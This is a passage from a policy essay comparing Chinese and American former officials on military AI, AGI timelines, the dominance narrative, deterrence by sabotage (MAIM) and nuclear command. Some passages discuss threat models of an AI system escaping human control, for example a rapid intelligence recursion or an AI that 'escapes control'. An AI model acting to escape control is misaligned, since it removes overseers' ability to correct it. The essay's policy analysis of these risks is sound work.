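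Two governments can agree faster than the many that negotiate by consensus at the UN. But in January, in the Stimson Center's *What China Wants* (2026), Zhou had predicted that the United States and China would come to dominate the world's arms sales because they lead in applying AI. If they also wrote the rules for AI weapons, other countries would be buying those weapons from the two governments that set the rules.

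### Yao on wars that spare soldiers

Yao made her argument at the Xiangshan Forum in 2019. Huang's *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* quotes her as saying that AI can make weapons more precise and decisions faster. She said that replacing soldiers with machines prevents casualties and may make combat more acceptable, "but in the same way it also makes war easier."

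Suppose a leader would accept 50 deaths among his own troops to seize a disputed reef. He won't attack if his planners expect 400, but he may if robot boats can do most of the fighting and the planners expect 20. If he does, the boats will have reduced his losses in a battle that would not have happened without them.

Whether machines save lives overall depends on how they affect both the number of deaths in a war and the chance of war. If they reduce the deaths in a war from 10,000 to 4,000 but raise the yearly chance of war from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, expected deaths double from 100 a year to 200. With the same reduction in deaths per war, machines save lives overall only if they make war less than two and a half times as likely.

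Some evidence points the other way. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people over the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have gone ahead if a pilot had died. Machines can therefore make governments more willing to take risks but also less likely to retaliate for a loss. The drone case doesn't test Yao's argument, which is about the decision to start a war.

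Better data and testing would reduce the dangers in Fu's 2020 essay, which come from machines that work badly. They wouldn't remove the danger Yao describes, which remains when the machines work perfectly and may even grow, because a leader will take more risks with weapons he can rely on. Human control doesn't solve it either, since a leader who sends robot boats to seize a reef has made the decision himself. Huang doesn't mention any remedy from Yao.

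Zhou's reasoning also differs from Fu's. Fu appeals to a danger that faces humanity and asks the two powers to respond together, while Zhou assumes only that neither military wants an accident. An American who accepts the dominance narrative could therefore support his hotlines and still want to win the race. But his measures do little about AI that nobody can control. Zhou also spent years in the defence ministry, where he became a kind of military diplomat, so his views are not those of a field commander.

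### The PLA's refusal to talk

Gregory Allen's CSIS article is the strongest evidence against taking these proposals as a sign of what the PLA would accept. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that during his time there the Pentagon twice asked the PLA for talks on reducing AI risks, and both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda. He names Zhou and Fu among the Chinese who were publicly calling for such diplomacy.

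His explanation is that China was winning praise for wanting dialogue without accepting any of the drawbacks of taking part. He also thinks statements by Chinese diplomats can't replace talks with officers. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry belongs to the government, so the ministry can't easily speak for the PLA, although Xi heads both.

This is one side's account. Gregory Allen does not give the dates of the requests or the reasons the Chinese gave, and he says the American government had not yet publicly acknowledged the refusals. Still, he was in a position to know, and the Chinese side could have disputed his description of an official exchange. The PLA did not reject every discussion of accidents. Zhou writes that in 2020 the two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, which then lapsed because of Covid and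 political tension.

Much has changed since 2022. Mid-level Chinese and US officials met in Geneva in May 2024, although *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024) notes that they weren't aiming for substantive outcomes. The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, the first of its kind. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang reads it as a move towards a more active role. By July 2026, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) was describing the intergovernmental dialogue on AI as resuming.

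China no longer refuses all discussion of AI. But Gregory Allen's complaint was mainly about the military, and none of these steps is the conversation he wanted between the Pentagon and the PLA. The two militaries have resumed other contacts, including a video call between regional commanders in 2024. Zhou's policy brief lists several of these contacts but doesn't mention AI as a subject of any of them.

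### What Chinese officers read

The PLA wants to match or surpass the American military by mid-century, and it treats AI as essential to that goal. In Xi's scheme, mechanization supplies modern weapons, and informatization connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization then uses AI to manage this information and speed up decisions. Yuan (2026) adds that Chinese writers now see generative AI as a way to advise commanders as a battle changes.

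Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest body, has called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase refers to a car passing the leader on a bend. A new kind of warfare may reduce the value of the forces in which the United States leads, so China has a reason to move quickly.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Liu. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16 and scholars at civilian universities 12.

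The writers had high hopes for AI, but many thought the PLA was still behind. They worried about poor data and sensors, insecure networks and weak testing. Many also feared that AI systems that commanders couldn't trust might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own side. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they show that Chinese experts have these worries but not how common the worries are. He also treated recommendations as signs of PLA weaknesses, since criticising the PLA openly can damage a career.

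A later study for RAND, an American research organisation, found a narrower set of concerns. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The main theme was the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Chinese writers wanted AI at every step, along with faster data links and machines that work in teams. They also wrote about using AI to move supplies.

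They did recognise some problems, including scarce data, commanders who understand too little about AI, and hidden weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. But Wang and colleagues find little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control, and suggest both as subjects for Track II talks. They warn that academic articles may not reflect what the PLA does in practice.

The difference between the two studies is weak evidence that Chinese officers have stopped worrying about escalation. The studies cover different years and different mixes of authors, Bresnick was looking for doubts, and censorship may have tightened.

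One article from the period RAND covered discusses both neglected subjects at length. On 21 January 2025 PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay by two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. Rong and Hu expect AGI, which an editor's note defines as human-level intelligence, to change war far more than earlier technologies did.

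Rong and Hu consider the idea that AGI could prevent wars by helping governments judge their rivals' strength correctly. They accept that it would reduce miscalculation but think it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They also argue that an army would lose much of the deterrent effect if it refused to let AGI fire weapons, but would leave life-and-death decisions to a machine if it allowed this. Citing Hinton, they ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must remain under human control.

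This is close to the warning Fu gave in Paris three weeks later. But the essay also tells soldiers to embrace AGI boldly, avoid falling behind and guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. It proposes no agreement with the United States. The English translator, who worked with AI assistance, saw no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to more practical uses of AI. The essay shows that PLA scholars could raise these dangers in the official newspaper, but not that commanders planned for AGI.

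### Why the two kinds of writing differ

Zhou writes in English to persuade foreigners that China is a reasonable rival, while PLA Daily prepares its readers for war. Officers also discuss the dangers of AI when they write in Chinese, so these concerns are not just for foreign audiences. They mostly ask whether Chinese systems will fail or an enemy will exploit them, whereas Zhou's English articles discuss how both sides can avoid a collision.

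Institutions partly explain this. It is natural for Zhou's old office, which managed relations with foreign militaries, to produce proposals for hotlines, and for the National Defense University, which trains commanders, to produce studies of future battles.

But one person can also hold both aims. When the host of the Stimson Center interview asked Zhou whether AI would be the foundation of state power or the death of civilisation, he talked mostly about weapons. He mentioned an official video of China's J-20 fighter flying in formation with a drone, and guessed that drones might make up a third of aircraft within ten years. He can want better drones and a hotline without contradicting himself. American analysts combine the same aims. Gregory Allen quotes three who warn the Pentagon against moving too slowly or too fast on AI, and consider moving too slowly the greater risk.

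This last explanation fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the PLA kept AI off the agenda when the Pentagon was willing to discuss it. Perhaps a military that believes it is behind has more to lose by revealing its weaknesses. If so, the PLA should become more willing to talk as it catches up, much as Zhou expects Beijing to do on nuclear weapons. Liu's argument suggests the opposite, because a military that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits just before it does.

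## American former officials on AGI, advantage and arms control

A country that believes it is ahead in AI may be as reluctant to accept limits as one that hopes to overtake it. In its final report in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China had the talent and ambition to pass the United States within a decade. The commission recommended keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. But it also wanted Washington to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same commitment from Beijing and Moscow, and open a dialogue with China on how AI could make a crisis more dangerous.

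The commissioners made this case without claiming that AGI was near. By 2025 some former officials were saying it was, mostly as a reason for the United States to stay ahead of China. Others argued for restraint, including several who also wanted the United States to win the AI competition.

### AGI within a presidential term

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan for the New York Times six weeks after Buchanan left the White House, where he had been President Biden's special adviser on AI. Klein said that people in laboratories and government now expected AGI within two or three years, and that he thought they were right.

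Buchanan's forecast was more cautious than the interview's title. He expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems", quite likely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. He defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, and said he didn't know whether it would quite arrive in the next four years, but he expected something like it that would be very broad and in some cases better than humans. When Klein asked whether such systems could replace people in demanding jobs, Buchanan said yes, "or key parts" of those jobs. That is a large qualification, because if software can write an intelligence analyst's reports but can't judge which source is lying, an agency will still need some analysts, though fewer than before.

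His evidence was the trend lines he had followed in the White House, which he thought were very clear. They are a good reason to expect better models but a weaker guide to when a model will do a whole job, because a test score doesn't measure everything the job requires.

Buchanan said the United States had to lead because AGI would bring economic, military and intelligence advantages. American satellites, for example, take far more pictures than people can examine, and AI could pick out the few that matter. AI could also find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks and repair weaknesses in American ones, and he didn't want China to be able to do this if the United States couldn't. He borrowed an argument from President Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the moon, in which Kennedy said the United States could help decide whether space became peaceful or a theatre of war only if it was pre-eminent.

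He feared that AI would give China's government more control over its people than any earlier autocracy had. He recalled a saying that heaven is high and the emperor is far away, meaning that distance used to leave people some freedom. It would no longer do so if AI watched everyone. But he also pointed out that Biden's executive order on AI had offered to work even with competitors on safety.

Later in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Buchanan said the Biden administration had laid a foundation for something its successors would have to deal with. Klein was frustrated that people who say the most transformative technology in history is coming rarely propose anything as dramatic when he asks what to do about it.

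Buchanan gave a fuller answer that autumn in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025), written with Tantum Collins, a former technology director on the National Security Council. They propose a deal in which the American government would help AI companies with electricity, visas for foreign scientists and protection against spies, and the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. They cite an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They also want to keep advanced chips from China, and criticise Trump for loosening the controls.

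They set no date for AGI. Most of their programme would be useful even if AGI were 20 years away or never arrived, including building more power stations and attracting more scientists.

### A lead that compounds

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) combined the imminence and dominance narratives in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a short Wall Street Journal article. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic. They expected that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and could complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing a weapon.

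Amodei and Pottinger make their case for dominance in one sentence: whoever advances most in the next four years will be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI will probably compound. They consider China the country most likely to surpass the United States economically and militarily if the United States fails to stay ahead. They want Washington to stop China from using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that can still import advanced American chips. They also want it to track exported chips and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. They recommend that the government assess the dangers of AI systems to Americans, but they don't propose talks with China.

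Colin Kahl was Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy and now leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he divides the US–China AI contest into five races. Countries compete to build the best models, to use AI in their economies, to use it in their armed forces and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which he wants both countries to avoid.

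In November 2025, Kahl thought the best Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, down from one or two years not long before. The gap in chips was still several years. But China had installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000, so China might be first to turn advances in AI into manufactured goods. Kahl gives no date for AGI. He assumes that China wants to dominate the most important technologies of the century, and he worries that Chinese models will spread censorship and surveillance to countries that adopt them.

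*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), gives the most dramatic account of what a lead could bring. Only Schmidt comes close to being a former official, through the commission he chaired. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares data for AI developers. The three distinguish two kinds of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals with, say, a cyberweapon that shuts down their power and water, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise the missiles too, perhaps by finding every submarine that carries them, leaving its rivals defenceless.

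| Text | Former office | Timeline | What a lead brings | China's assumed aim | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's interview with Klein | White House special adviser on AI | Something like AGI, quite likely by January 2029 | Better intelligence and cyber operations, and influence over how AI develops | Tighter control of its own people | Lead, but work with competitors on safety |
| Amodei and Pottinger | Pottinger: deputy national security adviser | 2027 | A much stronger position for decades | To catch up and surpass the United States | Stricter chip controls and data centres kept close to home |
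| Chivvis and Kahl | Kahl: undersecretary of defense | No date for AGI | Relative gains in wealth, arms and influence | To dominate the main technologies of the century | Compete, and discuss shared catastrophes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Schmidt: chair of the 2021 commission | No date for superintelligence | At the extreme, complete control over rivals | To survive by stopping an American monopoly | Deter any bid for monopoly, track chips and build them at home |

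### The dominance argument, premise by premise

Together, these four texts supply an argument that the United States must lead because AGI is near, the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage, and a rival would misuse that advantage. Only the article by Amodei and Pottinger comes close to making the whole argument.

Many of the people who say that **AGI is near** have a commercial interest in the claim. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI. Klein introduced Buchanan as someone the big labs weren't paying, but Buchanan's essay with Collins discloses that by the end of the year he was advising AI companies, including Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra (2025), another adviser in Biden's White House, was working for Anthropic when he told a Senate committee that Biden's administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley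 sold Washington an AI race* reports that Buchanan and Chhabra both belonged to the small group behind the October 2022 chip controls.

The reply is that a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and that Buchanan held his view before he advised the companies. A government also can't wait for certainty, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2029 would justify a good deal of preparation.

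But the date matters more for some policies, such as export controls, than for others. Amodei and Pottinger quote the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, as saying that export restrictions will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Counting from 2025, that lead lasts until between 2035 and 2040. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, China will have to build it with inferior chips, but by 2042 China may have its own chip industry, which the American controls will have given it a strong reason to build.

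**The first country gains a lasting advantage.** Hendrycks and colleagues explain how gains might compound through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. A system that did research at 100 times human speed could be copied 10,000 times. They write that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

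Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it starts such a recursion. Before its rival can start one too, the leader makes as much progress as would once have taken five years. The rival then speeds up as well and stays six months behind, but the leader now has ten times its original lead in capability. Whether that lead lasts depends on what the leader does with those six months and on whether the rival can copy its work.

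Copying has been the main reason to doubt that a lead would last. Kahl's own estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from years to months. In a later post, Anthropic attributed how close Chinese models were to talent, loopholes in the controls and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. If that is right, a lead lasts only as long as its owner can stop others from copying.

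Another objection is historical. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this neither kept the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe nor stopped it from building a bomb. Inventing something first also isn't the same as using it well. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank but suffered when Germany mastered it. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan discussed how America could win at the AI frontier and still lose a war.

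Defenders of the premise can reply that superintelligence differs from other weapons because it could speed up the invention of all of them. They can also point to chips. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while people still did most AI research, but AI that improves itself would need enormous computing power. Kahl himself put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and China's at about 10 percent in *The Myth of the AI Race*, according to the extract in *Foreign Affairs*. So the premise is plausible if AI research speeds up sharply and China can't get the chips, but doubtful otherwise.

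**A rival would misuse it.** The American authors have evidence of how the Chinese government uses technology. Kahl mentions Chinese models that avoid questions about Tiananmen Square, and smart-city systems that help foreign police watch citizens. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Foreign Affairs that Beijing can direct banks, industry and regulators towards a single national goal, and that civilian breakthroughs go directly to the military.

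The former officials have less evidence that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* from SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded, cites Xi's wish for China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and two Beijing institutes that openly aim to achieve AGI. But a country can want to lead in AI without a plan for AGI, and the two institutes are a small part of Chinese AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says that leading Chinese developers care less about AGI and that China treats AI as a means rather than an end.

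The reply is that a powerful system is dangerous whatever its builders intended, because a government that acquired one to improve its factories could still use it against Taiwan. But that fear should then apply to every government. When Klein asked Buchanan about the power AI would give the American state, Buchanan pointed to the laws and oversight that restrain its intelligence agencies. Kahl was less comfortable and called the United States an "increasingly imperfect" democracy. The comparison with China may still favour Washington, but that depends on American institutions continuing to work.

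**Therefore the United States must lead.** Someone could accept all three premises and still reject this conclusion, because a race may end with neither country in control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above ten percent if they thought the alternative was defeat.

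The best reply is that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. If the United States were a year ahead, it could spend nine months testing a dangerous system and still finish first. This holds only if someone can make the developers wait. Kahl notes that people in Silicon Valley think mainly about which American company will win. A company three weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose that lead if it spent nine months on testing, so the argument for a national lead is also an argument for regulation at home. Amodei and Pottinger recommend government assessments but do not propose a rule that would delay a model. Kahl thought the chance of slowing the race under Trump was zero.

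### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the dominance argument but use it to argue against a bid for dominance. They argue that if superintelligence could put every other country at its owner's mercy, those countries won't wait for that to happen. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily find such a project and that China would try to stop it.

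They call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It has three steps:

1. Each power watches the other's largest AI projects, by spying or through agreed inspections.
2. If it concludes that a project could produce a monopoly or escape control, it threatens to disable the project. It would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.
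3. Because each power expects this, neither makes the attempt.

They think China and the United States are already in this situation but that both need to maintain it. They propose that the two governments make clear what they would do at each stage, build large data centres away from cities, and find ways to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, in an agreement modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Meanwhile, the two countries would keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and compete in areas such as manufacturing.

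The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when there is little doubt about what has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a project succeeds, based on an estimate of what the project might become.

Deterrence can fail if Beijing and Washington disagree about how likely an American project is to produce a monopoly. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing rates an American monopoly as a loss of 100 and the conflict that might follow sabotage as a loss of 10. If sabotage is sure to work, Beijing gains from it whenever it thinks the project has more than a 10 percent chance of producing a monopoly. If Beijing puts the chance at 20 percent and Washington puts it at 2 percent, Washington will continue, believing that nobody has a reason to attack, and Beijing will attack. Both will have acted rationally on their own estimates. Hendrycks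 and colleagues recommend inspections, which would bring the estimates closer together, but deterrence would then depend on the kind of access that Kahl and others consider hard to arrange.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that if laboratories became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper concedes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

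MAIM also conflicts with what other Americans recommend. Buchanan and Collins want the government to help companies keep Chinese spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect laboratories against terrorists and rogue insiders, but they consider protection against a superpower impractical and think attempting it would make escalation more likely. An American president would find it hard to explain leaving the country's most valuable companies open to Chinese sabotage and then treating an attack on one of them as part of a stable arrangement.

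### Kissinger and Allison on nuclear arms control

Kissinger and Graham Allison used the Cold War to argue for negotiation. Kissinger had been secretary of state and national security adviser, and Allison an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton. They published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, a few weeks before Kissinger died.

Kissinger and Allison start from the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Much as *The Age of AI* does, they credit the constraints that leaders built up over several decades, including limits on arsenals and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They think unrestrained AI could be catastrophic too, and that China and the United States have a short period to act while they are the only AI superpowers.

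They don't claim that the old methods will work unchanged, and list three differences between the technologies:

- Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies are driving AI. Officials therefore have to negotiate with people in their own country as well as abroad.
- Nuclear weapons are objects that inspectors can count. AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly see how anyone is using it.
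- AI is spreading too fast for long negotiations. Governments have to agree on restraint before their security forces depend on it, as John Allen had also argued in 2020.

They therefore propose that Biden and Xi first discuss the dangers privately and tell each other what they are doing about them, then appoint an advisory group that includes scientists from both countries. A world body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow much later.

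The belief that AGI is near makes the third difference more serious. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 18 years after Hiroshima and first limited their missiles 27 years after it. If Amodei and Pottinger were right about 2027, Kissinger and Allison had about four years. In that time, two governments can hold a private conversation or set up a hotline, but they can't build an inspection system from nothing. So believing that AGI is near is a good reason to start with whatever can be finished quickly, rather than to give up on talks.

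Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the point about counting. They compare AI chips with enriched uranium because chips are physical, hard to make and necessary for the most capable models, so governments can track them. Like inspections of data centres, tracking chips would help limit the training of large models but not what an army does with a finished one, which was a large part of Kissinger and Allison's concern.

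### Shanahan on what reaches the president

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Before that he led Project Maven, which brought AI into American military intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomed Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons but thought it covered the easiest part of the problem. Like the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, he was more concerned about how AI might distort the information a leader receives before deciding.

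The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that are formally part of nuclear command, and many other sensors and networks feed information into them. Shanahan said in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state planning to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision-making, but he was almost certain that AI would enter the systems around them. A staff officer might use a chatbot to summarise reports about a rival's exercises, another officer copy the summary into an assessment, and a general present the assessment to the president without knowing that AI had contributed to it.

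He warns that people under pressure trust machines too much and that errors can spread from one system to the next. Suppose three AI systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a million cases, and a president who sees them agree has good reason to believe them. If their developers trained all three on the same flawed images, they may all be wrong once in 100 cases, and the president could not tell this from their agreement alone.

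Shanahan considered the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Better models would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because officers would also check them less. He proposes that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Washington could adopt this proposal now without China's cooperation, unlike most of the proposals for arms control.

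He also shares Qi's fear that a government might launch its missiles early if a rival's AI could find them all. He doubts that governments will soon sign a formal agreement, and recommends discussions at every level, from unofficial to official, along with clear public statements about human control. He shows that the US government has not always been keen on such statements. The State Department's original draft of a political declaration on military AI contained a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

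### Competing and negotiating at once

Shanahan spent years bringing AI into the American military, and he says he is not trying to stop its adoption. Sullivan writes about technological competition with China, but he was also national security adviser when Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement.

Kahl's emphasis has changed more visibly. At the start of Trump's second term, his Foreign Affairs article *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* began with the possibility that AGI might soon arrive and warned that the United States had no time to spare. By the end of 2025 he was publishing under the heading "The Myth of the AI Race", with a subtitle saying that neither country could achieve true dominance. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* likewise called it dangerously incomplete to treat the contest as a sprint to AGI. Editors often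 choose titles, and Kahl still wants the United States to stay ahead. But he seems to have given up the idea, if he ever held it, that staying ahead would settle the contest.

Kahl says Pottinger has written in favour of America's Cold War aim of containing a communist rival until it collapsed. Kahl considers that infeasible and probably reckless, since he doesn't expect China to collapse. If he is right, Washington will have to deal with the Chinese government for as long as AI is dangerous. He doubts that either country will agree to slow down, so he proposes that they discuss a few catastrophes neither wants, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or an AI system that escapes control. He expects Beijing to be interested in the second because the Communist Party is "obsessed with control".

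Schmidt has moved in a similar direction. In 2021 his commission wanted the United States to stay ahead, and in 2025 he warned that trying to get too far ahead would invite attack. He still wants American factories to make more chips and drones, but he now thinks China's ability to stop an American project could keep the peace.

Buchanan's position is harder to place. In March 2025 he stressed that leading didn't rule out working with the Chinese. In their essay eight months later, he and Collins don't propose talks with Beijing, but the omission may not mean much because the essay is about a bargain between Washington and American companies. They admit that a lead can't solve everything. It can prevent authoritarian states from using AI to reshape the world, they write, but an engineered virus or an accident with a powerful system is "trickier to mitigate".

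## How the Chinese and American accounts compare

In early 2025, Fu Ying mostly described AI as a shared danger, while Matt Pottinger mostly described it as a race to win. That contrast doesn't hold for all the Chinese and American writers. In 2020, it was the American John Allen, rather than Fu, who warned against an arms race, and the contrast also fits the retired officers poorly.

The contrast also depends on which Chinese texts one reads. Fu and Zhou wrote mostly for foreigners, while most of the Americans were telling other Americans what Washington should do. Two Chinese texts from 2026 help to correct for this difference in audience. In one, Lu Chuanying, a scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares how the two countries approach AGI. In the other, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, tells Chinese readers how their country should develop AI.

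### Lu Chuanying on two paths to AGI

Lu's paper, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, starts from a disagreement about how to build AGI. Some researchers think it requires a new understanding of intelligence and learning. Companies tend to think they can build it by making existing models larger and giving them more data and computing power. Lu thinks both camps give the state too small a role. Nobody knows which technical route will work, when AGI will arrive or how it will affect society, so a market left to itself might put most of its money into one route and find it hard to change course.

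Lu calls the American approach "model-centric". Its goal is AGI, and the government supports research and infrastructure while a few large companies build the models. Lu expects this to produce breakthroughs quickly, but to leave the country badly placed if the chosen route stalls. On China's "general-purpose infrastructure path", the government connects computing centres, opens factories and public services to AI, and spreads the technology through the economy. He thinks this approach is more stable but harder to coordinate, and that nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

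Suppose two governments each have a billion dollars to spend on AI. One helps a company train a larger model, and the other puts existing models into a thousand factories. The first country will reach AGI sooner if larger models lead to it, but the second will have better factories even if they don't.

Lu says China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. That may be literally true, but in April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

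Lu is much quicker to find AGI in American documents than in Chinese ones. He traces the American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 White House report, but that report agreed with experts who thought general AI was at least decades away. Several of his later examples are plans to lead in AI or build data centres. If these count as preparation for AGI, so does China's 2017 plan to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030. The two governments emphasise different things, but Lu exaggerates the contrast by applying a looser test to American documents.

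In a separate comment published by Fudan University, Lu (2026) said that industry had defined the term "AGI" more than scholarship had, and called AGI timelines "generally overly optimistic". His criticism of the timelines is hard to reconcile with his view that the date is unpredictable, because if he can't predict the date, he can't know that other people's predictions are too early. He probably means that the forecasters are too confident.

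### Miao Wei's advice to Chinese readers

Miao's article appeared on the theory page of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 11 March 2026. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Miao still has a senior seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Like Fu before 2023, he has left his old ministry but remains in public life.

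Miao presents AI as a competition among both companies and countries in the translation, but in the Chinese text it is *even more* a competition among countries. He thinks China has caught up and pulled ahead by publishing open models, and that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have eased the shortage of advanced chips. But he concedes that Nvidia and other American companies still control the best chips and the tools for using them. He wants Chinese companies, universities and research institutes to work together on these problems.

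Miao openly acknowledges that American companies are outspending Chinese ones on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, or just over $160 billion each. Leading Chinese AI companies each spent around 100 billion yuan in 2025, about $14 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. The average for the four American companies was more than eleven times as much, although the figures are for different years. Miao proposes finding new ways to finance Chinese AI and doesn't suggest that both countries spend less.

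The article does not mention restraint between states. In that day's newsletter, the word "restraint" appears only in reports about the war in Iran. Miao discusses risks at length, including data leaks, discrimination, deepfakes and AI that manipulates how people think. He wants safety duties for companies and regular emergency drills in fields such as healthcare and finance. These are limits on Chinese companies, and he would loosen some of them through "regulatory sandboxes", which let a company try out a product on a small scale without following every rule.

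He also calls for a global framework for AI governance, starting with pilot projects on cross-border data and cybercrime to build trust. But he never mentions military AI or an agreement with Washington.

The closest American parallel is the bargain that Buchanan and Collins proposed in 2025. They too wanted the state to help AI companies with electricity and skilled people. Miao reports that China added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025 alone. Even if these plants run at only a fifth of their capacity on average, they would supply 86 gigawatts, well above the 50 that Buchanan and Collins cited as the new power American AI would need by 2028. One difference is that Buchanan and Collins openly want AI companies to help the armed forces.

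Miao, a former Chinese official, describes AI as a national contest without adopting the dominance narrative. He does not claim that the leader gains a lasting advantage, and he gives no date for AGI. He does call generative AI an important step towards AGI, so he seems to think AGI is achievable.

### Six questions

The table gives each author's main answers. "No date" means only that the author's texts discussed here don't give one.

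| Question | Chinese texts | American texts |
|---|---|---|
| How soon may AGI come? | Fu in 2025 and Zhou: no date. Miao: not yet achieved, no date. Lu: most forecasts are too optimistic. | Allen in 2020: not mentioned. Amodei and Pottinger: 2027. Buchanan: something like it, quite likely by January 2029. Kahl: no date. |
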